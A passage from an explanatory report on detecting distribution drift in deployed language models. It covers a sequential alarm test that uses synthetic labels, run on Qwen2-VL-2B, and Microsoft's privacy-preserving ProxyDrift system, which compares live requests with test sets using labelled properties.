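The method then calculates a lower bound on the average loss so far and an upper bound on the normal loss. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The bounds limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. The experiments generally set this limit at 25%, and a stricter limit would delay alarms further.

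In the language model experiment, Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from five benchmarks on general knowledge, common sense and medicine. Each step had one human-labelled input and 15 others. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, chosen because a larger model had answered them wrongly. The average loss passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the same kind of test using only human labels raised one at about step 530.

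Synthetic labels shortened the 250-step delay by about 30 steps. The reduction depended on the quality of the labelling model. The alarm came at step 509 with a small Qwen model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a separate check without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

Averaging over the whole history also makes later shifts slower to detect. If the loss jumps at step 200 and the average passes the limit at step 280, the same jump at step 2,000 would not push the average past the limit until step 2,800. The operator could therefore combine the two kinds of monitor by starting a new average when the activation monitor raises an alarm and labeling more of the incoming inputs from that point. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the operator has to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

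### ProxyDrift: a production system without activations

Microsoft monitors drift in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users without recording any activations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, ProxyDrift. Privacy rules prevent the developers from reading users' requests, so a language model inside the protected environment labels each request on 17 properties, such as intent, tone, subject and expected output. Software measures four more, including length and language. Only these labels leave the protected environment.

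ProxyDrift compares the labels of live requests with those of the developers' test set. For each property, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. It then repeatedly shuffles the test set's frequencies among the possible values and calculates the average distance $d_{\text{random}}$. The alignment score is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{d_{\text{random}}}\right),$$

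so a distance of 0.1 against a random average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.8. The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to properties that overlap with others. Experts set the basic weights according to how much they expect each property to affect quality.

The developers' existing test set for creating Excel files scored 0.284 against a week of live requests from April 2026, while two synthetic sets that ProxyDrift generated to match live traffic scored 0.897 and 0.917. An LLM judge gave the Excel assistant lower marks on the matched requests than on the existing test set, with accuracy falling from 4.29 to 3.71 out of 5. The existing set therefore probably overstated how well the assistant worked for real users.

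ProxyDrift tracks the mix of requests, so a drop in alignment doesn't show harm either. Levit and colleagues looked for a link to harm in about 5,300 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Seven properties, including sentiment, intent and request length, predicted the ratings consistently, but each improved the predictions only slightly. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of positive ratings, which makes its results for individual labels hard to interpret.

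Labels like these can miss changes that none of the labeled properties describe, and the language model that assigns them adds errors and cost. Their advantage over activation scores is that people can read them. An operator with both can use the labels to investigate an activation alarm, for example by checking whether the share of German requests or spreadsheet tasks rose at the same time.
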